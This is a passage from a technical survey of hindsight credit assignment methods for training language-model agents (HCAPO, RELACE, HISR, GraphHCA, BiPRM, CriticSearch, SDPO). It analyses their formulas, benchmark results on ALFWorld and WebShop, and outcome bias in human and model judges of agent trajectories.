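Their method replays a finished attempt, replacing the actions at some randomly chosen steps with new samples from the policy. Wherever the state and action match the original, the replay reuses the recorded result, so chance affects both attempts in the same way. Elsewhere it samples a new result. The difference between the two returns measures the joint effect of the replaced actions. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a shared payoff, then split this effect between individual steps. The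 credit each step gets depends on the policy that supplies the replacements. In a small maze with a key and a door, replacing actions with random ones gave nearly equal credit to every step. When the replacement policy already knew how to walk to the goal, the steps after the door got almost no credit.

For training, Li, Lee and Bareinboim extended SkillLuck to 100 steps and compared their method with PPO, REINFORCE and eight credit assignment methods, including both versions of *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, the method of Mesnard and colleagues, COCOA and Hindsight-DICE. Each condition had 50 runs of up to 3,000 attempts. Without noise, several older methods matched or beat the new one. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* failed, which they attribute to both branches ending in the same observation. The Ambiguous Bandit exposed the same weakness in state-conditioned credit.

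The method beat all the others when noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward. This setting is extremely hard for any method that relies on whole returns, because the noise gives the return a standard deviation of about 29, while the average returns from the best play on each branch differ by only 0.45. Reducing the standard error of the average return to 0.45 would take about 4,000 attempts on each branch, which is more than the whole budget. Replaying with the same random draws avoids much of this noise.

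The second test, Combinatorial Lock, is a chain of 5 to 25 steps. Correct actions earn nothing until the end, when the agent gets a reward of 1. A shortcut at any step ends the attempt with a reward slightly below 0.5. Every run started with one perfect attempt in memory. Over 20 runs per length, only the new method worked beyond 10 steps, and all the older methods had collapsed by 15. The new method failed without a scheme that replays the most important parts of past attempts more often. With 16 replays for each attempt, it used fewer attempts than the older methods but no less simulation in total.

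A better estimate of h would hardly have helped the older methods here, because even exact credit under the current policy gives the agent almost no reason to continue. With 15 steps and a policy that chooses at random, the agent completes the remaining 14 steps once in 16,384 attempts, so the first correct action is worth only about 0.00003 more than the shortcut.

### From a few actions to free text

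Because the true credit is known, tests like these can show whether an estimator isolates the effect of an action, and why it fails when it doesn't, but not whether anyone could estimate h for a language-model agent. Apart from the simulated robots, the agents in these experiments choose from at most 21 actions, so a classifier's training data includes each action many times, followed by different outcomes. A language model rarely writes the same long reply twice, so the classifier would have to use other replies to estimate how common a given reply is among successes. There is usually no exact answer to check that estimate against.

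Replaying attempts is also harder outside a simulator. As Zhang notes, methods for language-model agents generally don't test alternative actions in the real environment. In one such method, a language model predicts how the attempt would have gone if a default action had replaced one of the turns. Changing the default action or the model changes what the score measures.

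## Training runs with language-model agents

Four methods from 2026 address the difficulty of estimating the hindsight distribution, h, for free text. HCAPO and RELACE put the outcome in a prompt and use the agent's own language model to compute how likely each action was. HISR trains a separate model to compute this likelihood, and GraphHCA estimates success probabilities instead of h. All four have higher reported success rates than GRPO on the same two benchmarks. But each changes several parts of the training at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from hindsight.

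### The two benchmarks

ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, has 3,827 tasks in six categories, according to Zhu and colleagues. The agent reads a description of the room and picks from a list of permitted commands. In an example from Chakrabarti and Indurthi, the agent must cool a potato and put it on the dining table. It goes to the table, takes a potato, goes to the fridge, cools the potato, returns to the table and puts the potato down, and only this sixth action earns a reward.

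WebShop is a simulated online store with over 1.1 million product pages and about 12,000 shopping requests. A request might be for a heather grey shirt in a youth fit, size medium, for under $30. The agent searches, opens a product page, selects the options and buys the product. The environment scores the purchase by how well it matches the request, and only a perfect score counts as a success.

HCAPO, RELACE and GraphHCA all train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They sample eight attempts per task, with at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. Different attempts often pass through the same rooms and pages, and RELACE and GraphHCA depend on this overlap. HCAPO and GraphHCA show the agent only its two most recent steps, so two visits to the same page involve nearly the same decision.

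### Re-scoring actions with the outcome in the prompt

HCAPO begins with a group of finished attempts. It adds the final state of a successful attempt to the prompt for each step, and the model computes the probability of the tokens that the agent actually wrote there. The model writes no new text. If the action has n tokens y₁ to yₙ, its hindsight score is

p_hind(a) = exp( (1/5n) · Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | earlier tokens, state, final state) )

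Without the 5, this would be the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The 5 moves all scores closer to 1, so that a mean probability of 0.5 becomes 0.87. HCAPO then divides each score by the average score of all steps in the attempt and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. This gives a weight ρₜ, which multiplies the attempt's reward R:

Qᴴₜ = ρₜ · 0.95^(T−t) · R

where T is the last step. HCAPO subtracts the group's mean from Qᴴ, divides by the standard deviation and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. If this step term is negative in a successful attempt, HCAPO replaces it with zero. An optional smoothing step averages each Qᴴ with that of the following step.

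The hindsight ratio should have the policy's original probability, π, in its denominator. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* correctly states that averaging h for one action over all possible outcomes gives π. It then replaces this average with the mean score over the steps of a single attempt. Those steps are different actions in different states and share one outcome, so their mean does not estimate π for any of them.

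As a result, HCAPO gives high weights to predictable actions. Suppose a successful attempt consists of an opening step that the policy always takes, followed by action a from the two-action task. The true ratios are 1 for the opening step and 1.6 for a. HCAPO instead divides their hindsight probabilities, 1 and 0.8, by the mean of 0.9, which gives 1.11 and 0.89 (leaving out the factor of 5). The opening step therefore gets more credit than a, even though only a made a difference to the outcome.

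RELACE corrects this by also scoring each action in its original context and dividing the hindsight score by the original one. It then divides each ratio by the attempt's mean ratio and applies the same limits. In the example, this gives 0.8 for the opening step and 1.2 for a, which is the right order. RELACE also compares each action's weighted return only with those of other actions taken from a matching state, meaning one whose text is at least 95% similar. A state with no match gets no step credit. RELACE keeps HCAPO's smoothing and its mask on negative step terms, but multiplies the reward by 0.6 instead of 0.95 for each remaining step.

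### Whether a prompted score behaves like h

Both methods assume that a language model with the outcome in its prompt approximates h. Nobody trained the model to do this, and the wording of the prompt affects the result. In WebShop, RELACE's template replaces the shopping request with an instruction to reach an exact target page, rather than simply adding the outcome to the task.

In Chakrabarti and Indurthi's training logs, this appears to change the scores a great deal. Over the first 50 training steps on WebShop, executed actions had an average score of 0.921 in their original context and only 0.279 with the outcome. A true h should give higher scores with the outcome, on average, because the outcome adds information that makes the action taken easier to predict. This guarantee applies to the log-probability of whole actions, whereas RELACE's scores adjust for length, but that difference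 is unlikely to explain such a large gap. One possible cause is that the agent's written reasoning refers to the shopping request, which the prompt with the outcome no longer contains.

Dividing by the attempt's mean ratio removes any drop that affects all steps equally, but it doesn't correct for a drop that is larger for steps whose text mentions the request. Chakrabarti and Indurthi call the scores proxies and say that the theorem doesn't make their estimator unbiased. They also report that the average weight stays very close to 1 throughout training, but dividing by the mean makes that almost inevitable.

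The HCAPO paper also reports that the model easily identifies a final action like cleaning an object as useful, but sometimes gives lower scores to the earlier actions that made it possible, such as walking and opening containers. Smoothing is meant to pass some credit back to these actions, but it reaches only one step back, so it can't help an action whose benefit comes ten steps later.

### A trained hindsight model

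In *HISR*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) first train a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters to imitate successful expert attempts. The agent then makes ten attempts at each training task. GPT-4o divides these attempts into segments that each cover one sub-goal, such as finding a bowl and picking it up. A reward model then learns to score each segment so that an attempt's scores add up to its outcome.

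Lu and colleagues train the hindsight model separately, by hiding one of the agent's replies and having the model restore it from everything before and after. For each reply, they divide its probability under this model by its probability under the policy, take the geometric mean over its tokens and raise it to the power of 1/0.3. This exponent enlarges the differences between actions, unlike HCAPO's factor of 5, which shrinks them. They add up the results within each segment, multiply each sum by the segment's reward and rescale. They then add a smaller reward for commands that the environment can execute and train the agent on the combined signal with PPO.

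Giving the hindsight model all later turns can cause the leakage problem that arises when h depends on a detailed future. In ALFWorld, after the agent takes a bowl out of the fridge, the next observation is a message that it picked up the bowl from the fridge. The model can copy the hidden command from this message, which pushes the ratio towards 1/π whether or not the command was useful.

In one published example, an agent that has to cool a pot and put it on a stove burner begins by checking the toaster, where it finds nothing. That useless step has an importance of 0.209. The next three segments have importances of 0.249, 0.409 and 0.134, but they contain two, three and one turns. That is between 0.12 and 0.14 per turn, so the toaster step scores highest per turn. Leakage would produce a high ratio here, because few agents would look for a pot on a toaster and the next observation names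 the toaster. This is only one attempt, but it also shows that adding up ratios favors longer segments.

The segment scores act as rewards, so moving reward to an earlier segment can also take credit away from the action that earned it. The hindsight model stays fixed during reinforcement learning while the policy changes. Lu and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest updating the hindsight model during training.

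### Success probabilities from a merged graph

GraphHCA needs only the success probabilities before and after each action. To estimate them, Zhu and colleagues merge the eight attempts at a task into a graph. Each distinct state becomes a node, and each action an arrow to the next state. The estimate for a state is

Φ(s) = 0.95 · (average of Φ over the states that followed s)

where the average counts each next state as often as the agents went there. Success has the value 1 and failure 0. The program applies this formula to all states repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. Because of the factor of 0.95, they always settle on a single solution, even if the agents walked in circles.

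Merging pools evidence across attempts. Suppose four agents open the fridge, and then three finish the task and one gets lost. The state with the open fridge has a success rate of 75%, before discounting. All four agents get the same credit for opening the fridge, including the one that failed.

GraphHCA standardizes the step credits (the changes in log Φ) within each state, so where the actions led to only two different values of Φ, an ordinary difference in values would give exactly the same credit. The form of the hindsight ratio therefore matters only in states with three or more different values of Φ, and GraphHCA is otherwise a way to estimate values from a group of attempts.

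### Multiplying a return by its own ratio

The theorem in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* multiplies rewards by the ratio for one particular action and averages over all attempts from the state, whichever action they took. HCAPO and RELACE instead multiply each attempt's return by the ratio of the action taken in that attempt. Neither paper works out what this would estimate if the ratios were exact, but the calculation is short. When success is worth 1 and failure 0, the ratio for an action is Q/V. Attempts that begin with the action have an average return of Q. The product therefore averages

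(Q/V) · Q = Q²/V

In the two-action task, this gives 0.64/0.5 = 1.28 for a and 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 for b, but the correct values are 0.8 and 0.2. The return already reflects that a succeeds more often, and the ratio counts it again.

The actions in a state keep their order, because a larger Q always has a larger square, but the sign of an action's credit may change. For example, if three equally common actions have Q values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the middle one is exactly average and has an advantage of 0. But the values of Q²/V are 1.62, 0.5 and 0.02, with a mean of 0.71, so the middle action gets a credit of −0.21. Training would still favor the best action, so this bias is fairly mild.

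The treatment of individual attempts is a bigger concern. The next table applies the HCAPO formula to ten attempts at the two-action task, distributed in exactly the expected proportions. It uses exact ratios and leaves out the discount, the clipping and the division by the attempt's mean.

| Action and result | Share of attempts | GRPO advantage | Step term | Sum without the mask | Sum with the mask |
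|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, success | 0.4 | +1 | +1.21 | +2.21 | +2.21 |
| a, failure | 0.1 | −1 | −0.89 | −1.89 | −1.89 |
| b, success | 0.1 | +1 | −0.37 | +0.63 | +1.00 |
| b, failure | 0.4 | −1 | −0.89 | −1.89 | −1.89 |

The step term correctly penalizes b for its lucky success. The mask then removes this penalty because the attempt succeeded, and the agent gets the same +1 as with GRPO. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls the mask a "do-no-harm" measure, and it protects useful steps from errors in the scores. But one of the main reasons to use hindsight is to tell lucky steps from good ones in successful attempts. On average, b still gets −1.32 with the mask, compared with −1.39 without it, so in this example the mask weakens the signal but doesn't reverse it.

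Clipping can remove the penalty even without a mask. If weights are clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2, a success after b has a Qᴴ of 0.8, while the average over the ten attempts is 0.56, so the step term is positive. It could become negative only if most attempts succeeded.

The two failures in the table get identical scores, although one followed the better action. A failed attempt has a reward of 0 (apart from small penalties for invalid commands), which stays 0 when multiplied by any ratio. HCAPO and RELACE therefore don't use hindsight to rank the steps of a failed attempt. RELACE can still distinguish between those steps by comparing matching states, since failing from a state where other attempts succeeded is worse than failing from one where every attempt failed. GraphHCA can give positive credit to a good step in a failed attempt, as in the fridge example.

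### Reported success rates

HCAPO raised the success rate of the 7-billion-parameter model from 66.1% with GRPO to 73.8% on WebShop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld. RELACE reached 96.35% on ALFWorld and 79.43% on WebShop with the smaller model. These are averages over three random seeds for HCAPO and GraphHCA, and Chakrabarti and Indurthi also report means over seeds. GRPO appears three times in the table below because each paper gives different results for it:

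| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| HCAPO with smoothing | 87.2 | 96.9 | not reported | not reported |
| RELACE | 96.4 | 97.7 | 79.4 | 82.3 |
| GraphHCA | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| GRPO, as given for HCAPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GRPO, as given for RELACE | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, as given for GraphHCA | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |

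The HCAPO paper took its baseline results from earlier publications instead of rerunning the baselines. The two later papers report GRPO results of 75.0% and 75.4% on WebShop with the larger model, both above HCAPO's 73.8%, so HCAPO shows no gain there when compared with them. On ALFWorld, HCAPO still beats their GRPO results by between 8 and 18 points.

The later papers in turn copied HCAPO's results for the version without smoothing. With smoothing, HCAPO matches GraphHCA's 96.9% on ALFWorld at 7 billion parameters and comes within a point of RELACE, which also uses smoothing. Smoothing added 5.5 points for the larger model but only 0.2 for the smaller one, so its effect is hard to predict.

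The most informative comparison is probably with GiGPO, a 2025 method that compares the discounted returns of actions taken from the same state and uses no hindsight. In the HCAPO paper, GiGPO scores 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop with the larger model. HCAPO scores 0.6 and 1.0 points higher, which is well within the variation between seeds. On seven question-answering datasets in which the agent uses a search engine, the reported averages are 48.3% for HCAPO and 47.2% for GiGPO. But HCAPO's seven individual results average only 47.3%, almost the same as GiGPO's reported average.

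Lu and colleagues' results aren't comparable with the others, because they used a different model, different step limits and an agent that had already learned from experts. HISR succeeded on 83.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 79.1% for the best earlier method in their comparison and 73.4% for GRPO. On WebShop it reached 69.1%, against 64.1% and 61.8%. On VirtualHome, another simulation of household tasks, it reached 59.1%, against 53.4% and 51.2%.

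The methods also differ in how much computation and setup they require. Re-scoring the actions took 8.3% of HCAPO's training time and 8.0% of RELACE's, because processing existing text is much faster than generating it. GraphHCA's calculations took 0.14 seconds per training iteration, or 0.06% of the iteration time. HISR requires the most setup because it needs expert attempts, two additional trained models and GPT-4o to segment about 90,000 attempts.

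### Which part of the method helps

The HCAPO paper doesn't report an experiment that isolates the hindsight weights by setting them all to 1 and leaving everything else unchanged. Its ablation varies the size of the whole step term, and success on ALFWorld with the smaller model rises from 72.8% without the term to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0% at full size. But even with every weight at 1, that term would still contain the discount, which GRPO lacks. In an eight-step attempt, the discount alone makes the last step's return 1.4 times that of the first. The weights probably vary less than this, because the factor of 5 keeps the scores close together.

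The same uncertainty affects the finding that HCAPO produces shorter attempts. On WebShop, its agents needed about 5.8 steps on average, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. The paper attributes this to lower scores for redundant actions, but a discount also rewards shorter attempts and could explain some or all of the difference.

RELACE uses an even stronger discount. One extra step before success multiplies the return by 0.6, a larger change than lowering a hindsight weight from its maximum of 1.2 to its minimum of 0.8. If two agents leave the same state and one takes one more step to succeed, the faster one therefore gets the higher return whatever the weights are, at least before smoothing. The GiGPO baseline uses a discount of 0.95, so RELACE's advantage over it may come partly from the discount.

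Chakrabarti and Indurthi tested the effect of removing the denominator, π, by weighting returns by the hindsight score alone. Success on WebShop with the smaller model was 75.8%, compared with 79.4% for the full method and 73.8% for GiGPO. This agrees with the theory, which requires dividing by π, but the 3.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between the full method's seeds. In another variant, they weighted the return of the action but not the returns it was compared with, and success never rose above 60.9%. This shows that both sides of the comparison need the same scale, but it isn't evidence that hindsight helps.

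HISR has the cleanest ablation of hindsight weights. Removing them while keeping the segment rewards lowered success from 83.6% to 80.6% on ALFWorld, from 59.1% to 55.1% on VirtualHome and from 69.1% to 63.7% on WebShop. But Lu and colleagues give single figures with no spread, and the ALFWorld difference is only four of 134 test tasks. Segment length can't explain the drop on WebShop, because GPT-4o left 89% of those attempts undivided and Lu and colleagues therefore scored single turns. The ablation shows that the weights helped, but not that they measured each action's effect on the outcome.

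Zhu and colleagues replaced the average in GraphHCA's formula with the highest value among the next states, without changing the rest of the training. Success on ALFWorld with the smaller model fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to the 91.0% of GraphGPO, an earlier method that scores steps by the shortest path to success. Taking the highest value wrongly assumes that the agent will always continue in the best way found. Using the step credit without the GRPO advantage gave 92.5%, so most of the gain over GRPO's 71.1% comes from the comparison of states.

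On Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent sees images and can't undo a bad push, GraphHCA reached 84.0%, compared with 79.0% for GiGPO and 71.1% for GRPO. GraphHCA's results are good evidence for averaging over what the agent actually does next. They are weaker evidence about hindsight, because GraphHCA's credit doesn't depend on how the particular attempt ended.

### Little room at the top and few successes at the start

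ALFWorld scores can no longer separate the best methods. Chakrabarti and Indurthi use validation batches of 128 tasks, so one task is worth 0.8 points, and the difference between RELACE and GraphHCA with the larger model is about one task. WebShop leaves more room for improvement, but a high score may depend mostly on learning how its store works. Chakrabarti and Indurthi report that GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model, succeeded on only 25.3% of WebShop tasks without training, although it succeeded on 86.0% of ALFWorld tasks.

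Both benchmarks also suit these methods unusually well because their attempts are short, their states repeat, and their transitions are mostly deterministic. None of the four papers tests an agent that edits code or browses the live web. In those settings, GraphHCA would find few states to merge and RELACE would find few to compare.

The work on TRCA, another credit assignment method, raises a different objection, that successful examples are scarce early in training, when the agent most needs guidance. Before training, for example, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeds on 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks. If every task were equally hard, all eight attempts in a group would fail 72% of the time, and because some tasks are harder than others, the true share is probably higher. In such a group, HCAPO and RELACE multiply their ratios by zero, and GraphHCA's success probabilities are zero everywhere,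 so all three methods provide no more signal than GRPO does.

The step-level methods seem to learn faster once there are some successes. After 50 training steps on WebShop with the smaller model, RELACE had reached 39.1% and GiGPO 23.7%. GraphHCA matched GRPO's final success rate in about a third of the training steps. In Sokoban, though, GraphHCA, GraphGPO, GiGPO and GRPO all stayed near 20% for the first twenty updates. HISR mostly avoids this slow start by first training its agent to imitate experts, which brings it to 73.1% on ALFWorld before reinforcement learning begins.

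## Judges that read the finished trajectory

HCAPO, RELACE and HISR compute how likely each action was given the outcome. A simpler approach is to give a language model the finished attempt and ask it to grade every step. Whether seeing the later steps helps the model depends on what the grade should measure.

### Correct steps and good decisions

A judge can score a step on whether it was correct, or on whether it was a good decision given what the agent knew at the time. Suppose a coding agent assumes, without looking, that a function returns a list. If the function does return a list, the step was correct, but it was still a poor decision if checking would have taken one command and a mistake would have broken the program. An agent that looks for a date in the most likely of three documents makes a good decision even if the date isn't there.

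Hindsight is safer for judging whether a step was correct than whether it was a good decision. A step is already correct or incorrect when the agent takes it, and later steps can help show which. For example, if the agent is wrong about what type a function returns, a crash ten steps later can reveal the error, just as a later contradiction can expose an early mistake in a proof. The quality of a decision depends on how likely each result was beforehand, and a single result is weak evidence of that. A good result can also make a poor decision look sound.

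It isn't completely safe even there, because faulty steps sometimes lead to a correct answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a comparison of model judges, describes a bias called "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and checks only whether the final result is correct.

### Reading a solution in both directions

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, introduce BiPRM, which scores each step of a mathematical solution twice. The forward pass reads the steps in their normal order. The backward pass uses the same model but receives the steps in reverse, starting with the final answer. For a question q and steps x₁ to x_T, the two scores are

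forwardₜ = f(xₜ | q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

backwardₜ = f(xₜ | q, xₜ₊₁, …, x_T)

The first is a prefix score and the second a hindsight score that ignores the earlier steps. A small network, called the gate, then uses the model's internal state in both passes to choose a weight σₜ between 0 and 1:

scoreₜ = σₜ · forwardₜ + (1 − σₜ) · backwardₜ

The gate adds 0.3% to the number of parameters. Scoring takes twice the computation, but only about 5% more time because the two passes run in parallel.

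Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested BiPRM on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error. The test measures how well a model finds that error or recognizes a flawless solution. Across four groups of problems and three training objectives, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 24.6 with the forward pass alone and 30.2 with BiPRM, a gain of 23%. The paper reports 37.7%, the average of the twelve relative gains, which gives a lot of weight to settings with low starting scores. The score rose from 13.3 to 32.9 in one setting, but only from 50.7 to 50.8 in another.

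Combining any two models might have helped, so they also compared BiPRM with pairs of models that read in the same direction. This comparison used a different task, in which the scorer picks one of up to 128 solutions and gets credit if the final answer is correct. Averaged over their twelve settings, the results were:

| Scorer | Correct picks (%) |
|---|---|
| One forward model | 46.9 |
| One backward model | 46.3 |
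| Two forward models | 47.7 |
| Two backward models | 47.7 |
| BiPRM | 50.9 |

The two directions therefore complement each other. But a backward pass can do well on this task by checking the final answer against the question, without judging the steps.

One of the published examples suggests that this happens. A solution has to find a formula for the sequence 1, 3, 7, 15, and its second step wrongly proposes 2n − 1. The forward pass gives this step 1.00, the backward pass gives it 0.29, and the combined score is 0.31, so the gate almost ignored the forward pass. Zhang, Gao and colleagues explain that the backward pass could reject the final formula by comparing it with the question, without following the derivation. However, a better forward model could have caught the mistake without seeing the later steps, because the first step had already listed 7 as the third term, where the proposed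 formula gives 5.

The backward pass was more accurate on early steps, roughly 10% to 30% of the way through a solution, while the forward pass was more accurate near the end. The gate learned to weight them accordingly. Each pass does best once it has read most of the solution, and the backward pass, which starts from the end, has done so by the time it reaches the early steps. The labels in this comparison came from sampled continuations, so it measures how well each pass predicts whether a solution can still succeed rather than whether a step is correct.

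BiRM has a similar name but doesn't use hindsight. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) train one model with two outputs. The first, g, estimates whether the steps so far are correct, and the second, h, estimates the probability of reaching the right answer from there. This h is unrelated to the hindsight distribution. The total score is g + βh, where β is the weight on h. Both outputs depend only on the steps so far, so the second "direction" is a forecast.

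Unlike BiPRM, BiRM can guide a solution while a model is still writing it. On a set of 500 competition problems, beam search was 3.8 points more accurate with BiRM than with an ordinary process reward model.

### Grading searches with the answer available

*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies hindsight grading to agents that answer questions with a search engine. After each attempt, a second language model, the critic, receives the question, the full trajectory and the correct answer. It labels each search turn Good if the search led towards useful information, or Bad if it produced misleading or redundant evidence. Training doesn't change the critic.

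Each Good turn gets an equal share of a total credit of 1, and each Bad turn gets 0. The weight of a turn in the policy update is

0.25 · (share of credit) + 0.75 · (GRPO advantage)

Suppose the critic labels three turns Good, Bad and Good. If the attempt has a GRPO advantage of +1, the turns get +0.875, +0.75 and +0.875. If the advantage is −1, they get −0.625, −0.75 and −0.625. The outcome still determines the sign, so a Bad turn in a successful attempt becomes more likely. Good turns still get positive weights when every attempt in a group fails, so the method can learn from such groups, unlike HCAPO, RELACE and GraphHCA.

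Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which could search up to four times per question. They tested them on four sets of questions that require combining several facts. The ablations for the larger agent gave these percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Training signal | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 41.8 | 40.0 | 18.7 | 40.8 | 35.3 |
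| Critic without the correct answer | 44.9 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.6 | 36.6 |
| Critic with the correct answer | 44.2 | 42.8 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 38.4 |

Giving the critic the correct answer added 1.8 points on average, but most of that comes from Bamboogle, where the 5.6-point gain amounts to seven of 125 questions. A larger critic, with 30 billion parameters, raised the smaller agent's average from 34.3 to 36.5. With the same critic, the larger agent's average fell from 38.4 to 37.7 because it did worse on Bamboogle, although it improved on the other three sets. The paper nevertheless claims that the larger critic gave a higher average in both cases.

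None of these experiments removed the later turns from the critic's input. A critic that read each search and its results, but nothing after them, might have worked as well. The ablations therefore support grading each turn, and to some extent using the correct answer, but they don't show that reading ahead helps. *ABSeeker* (2026) relies even more on the answer, working backwards from verified answers to build the supervision for each step.

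Zhang, Huang and colleagues also compared grades with human labels on 20 trajectories. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model than the critics used in training, agreed with people about 80% of the time. Agreement was lowest when every turn was graded by the attempt's outcome, and the critic's agreement fell moderately when it wasn't given the correct answer. The comparison is useful evidence if the human labels are sound, but knowing the outcome can distort people's judgments too.

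### Outcome bias in people

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision from −3 to +3. In one case, a physician recommends a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated one version in which the operation succeeded and another in which the man died. Across seven such pairs, decisions with good outcomes scored 0.70 points higher on average.

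Judging a decision by its outcome can be reasonable when the observer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A patient's death, for example, is some evidence that the physician ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey tried to remove this reason for relying on the outcome by giving participants the relevant probabilities. A model that grades a transcript is in a similar position to those participants, because it can read nearly everything the agent read.

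A later experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where hidden knowledge can't play a role. Forty participants rated decisions from −30 to +30. When a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, they rated his decision +7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his decision +15.1 on average if they learned that the gamble would have lost and +9.3 if it would have won. Knowing the result of the option not taken therefore also affects ratings, which matters for judges that have the correct answer.

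Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people in a preregistered study. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier rating. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. These differences are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases in the original study, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the original participants rated both versions.

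Telling people to ignore the outcome may not be enough. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said outcomes shouldn't count, but still showed the bias. In the replication, only 44 participants took this view, and their ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations. Most of the others thought the outcome should count, so people who label agent trajectories may need explicit instructions about which question to answer. Neither study included a version without an outcome, so it's unclear whether success raises the ratings or failure lowers them.

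### Outcome bias in model judges

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of whether model judges change their step grades when only the stated outcome changes. The closest experiment is *Lessons from Luck* (2026), which studies agents that write lessons for themselves after a task. It uses 256 artificial tasks, each with two tools whose reliability is recorded. A scripted earlier attempt uses the better or the worse tool, and the experimenters set its outcome to success or failure. A model writes a lesson from this attempt, and a new session of the same model reads the lesson and chooses a tool.

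The rate of choosing the worse tool after an unlucky failure fell to 7.5% when three sentences about decision quality were added to the instructions for writing lessons. This suggests that chance results affect the lessons and that instructions can reduce the effect. But the experiment measures later choices, and a judge that grades steps might behave differently.

A direct test could use the same kind of task. Each trajectory would have three versions, identical through the choice of tool. After that choice, one version would show a success, one would show a failure, and one would end. The judge would receive the reliability figures and grade the choice. An unbiased judge would give all three versions the same grade. If the grades differed, comparing them with the grade for the version that ends at the choice would show whether successes raise grades or failures lower them.

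The test would also need trajectories in which a later step exposes a factual error, because otherwise a judge that ignored everything after the graded step would get a perfect score. Matched versions matter here too. *trajectory-judge* (2026) warns that without them, a judge can get credit for detecting problems it didn't detect.

Outcome bias wouldn't necessarily teach an agent the wrong behavior. In the two-action task, suppose a judge starts from the true advantages, +0.3 for a and −0.3 for b, then adds 0.5 after a success and subtracts 0.5 after a failure. Action b then gets +0.2 when it succeeds, and a gets −0.2 when it fails, so the grade has the wrong sign in a fifth of all attempts. The average grades, +0.6 for a and −0.6 for b, still rank the actions correctly, but individual grades again contain the noise that a step-level judge was supposed to remove.

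The bias does more harm when the judge gives only Good or Bad labels, because averaging may not correct the wrong ones, as in the example of the agent that paid to look at the coin. CriticSearch uses such labels and counts redundant searches as Bad. A critic that already has the answer can easily judge a confirming search redundant, even if the agent had good reason to check.

### Telling neutral steps from wrong ones

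*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 language models grade the steps of finished attempts. The benchmark contains 1,000 attempts at search, tool-use and customer-service tasks. Human experts labeled each of the 8,509 steps +1 if it was correct and made progress, 0 if it was reasonable but had little effect, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Two experts labeled every attempt and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

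The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. It found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of attempts. The best of the models that the paper classes as open-source, which has 30 billion parameters, reached 68.5% and 52.0%. (Newer models may do better.)

Neutral steps were the hardest to label. Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two leading models and found that both gave too many positive labels and often mistook neutral steps for useful ones. Overall accuracy hardly reflects this weakness because neutral steps make up only about 3% to 10% of each part of the benchmark, so a judge that never used the neutral label could still score above 90%.

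Fan and colleagues say the task is difficult because a neutral step often can't be recognized from the step alone. Whether a search was useful, for example, may depend on whether the agent later relied on what it found. All 20 models had the complete attempt and still had difficulty, so access to the later steps was not enough.

The labels combine correctness, usefulness and decision quality. Opening a valid link that turns out to be dead counts as neutral, although it may have been the best available choice. Repeating a failed action without changing the strategy counts as wrong (−1), which is a judgment about the decision. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. A sensible action based on an earlier misreading therefore gets the same label as the misreading.

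In the HotpotQA part of the benchmark, the experts marked 64.6% of steps as wrong in failed attempts and 14.0% in successful ones. Much of this gap is probably real, because mistakes cause failures. The rule about dependent steps also widens it. But the experts read complete attempts and had reference material, including official solutions, so some of the gap could be outcome bias. A model trained to match these labels would learn any such bias too.

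## Experiments with teachers that have seen the answer

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which shows a model feedback on its own answer and measures how much the feedback changes the probability of each token. SDPO uses these changes in place of a judge's grades for each step, which a training method would have to turn into updates. The scorer is called the self-teacher because it is the same model as the agent, with the feedback added to its prompt, and the agent is called the student.

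### How SDPO scores an answer

In one of their examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. SDPO proceeds as follows:

1. The student answers without any extra information. Its function returns `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n.
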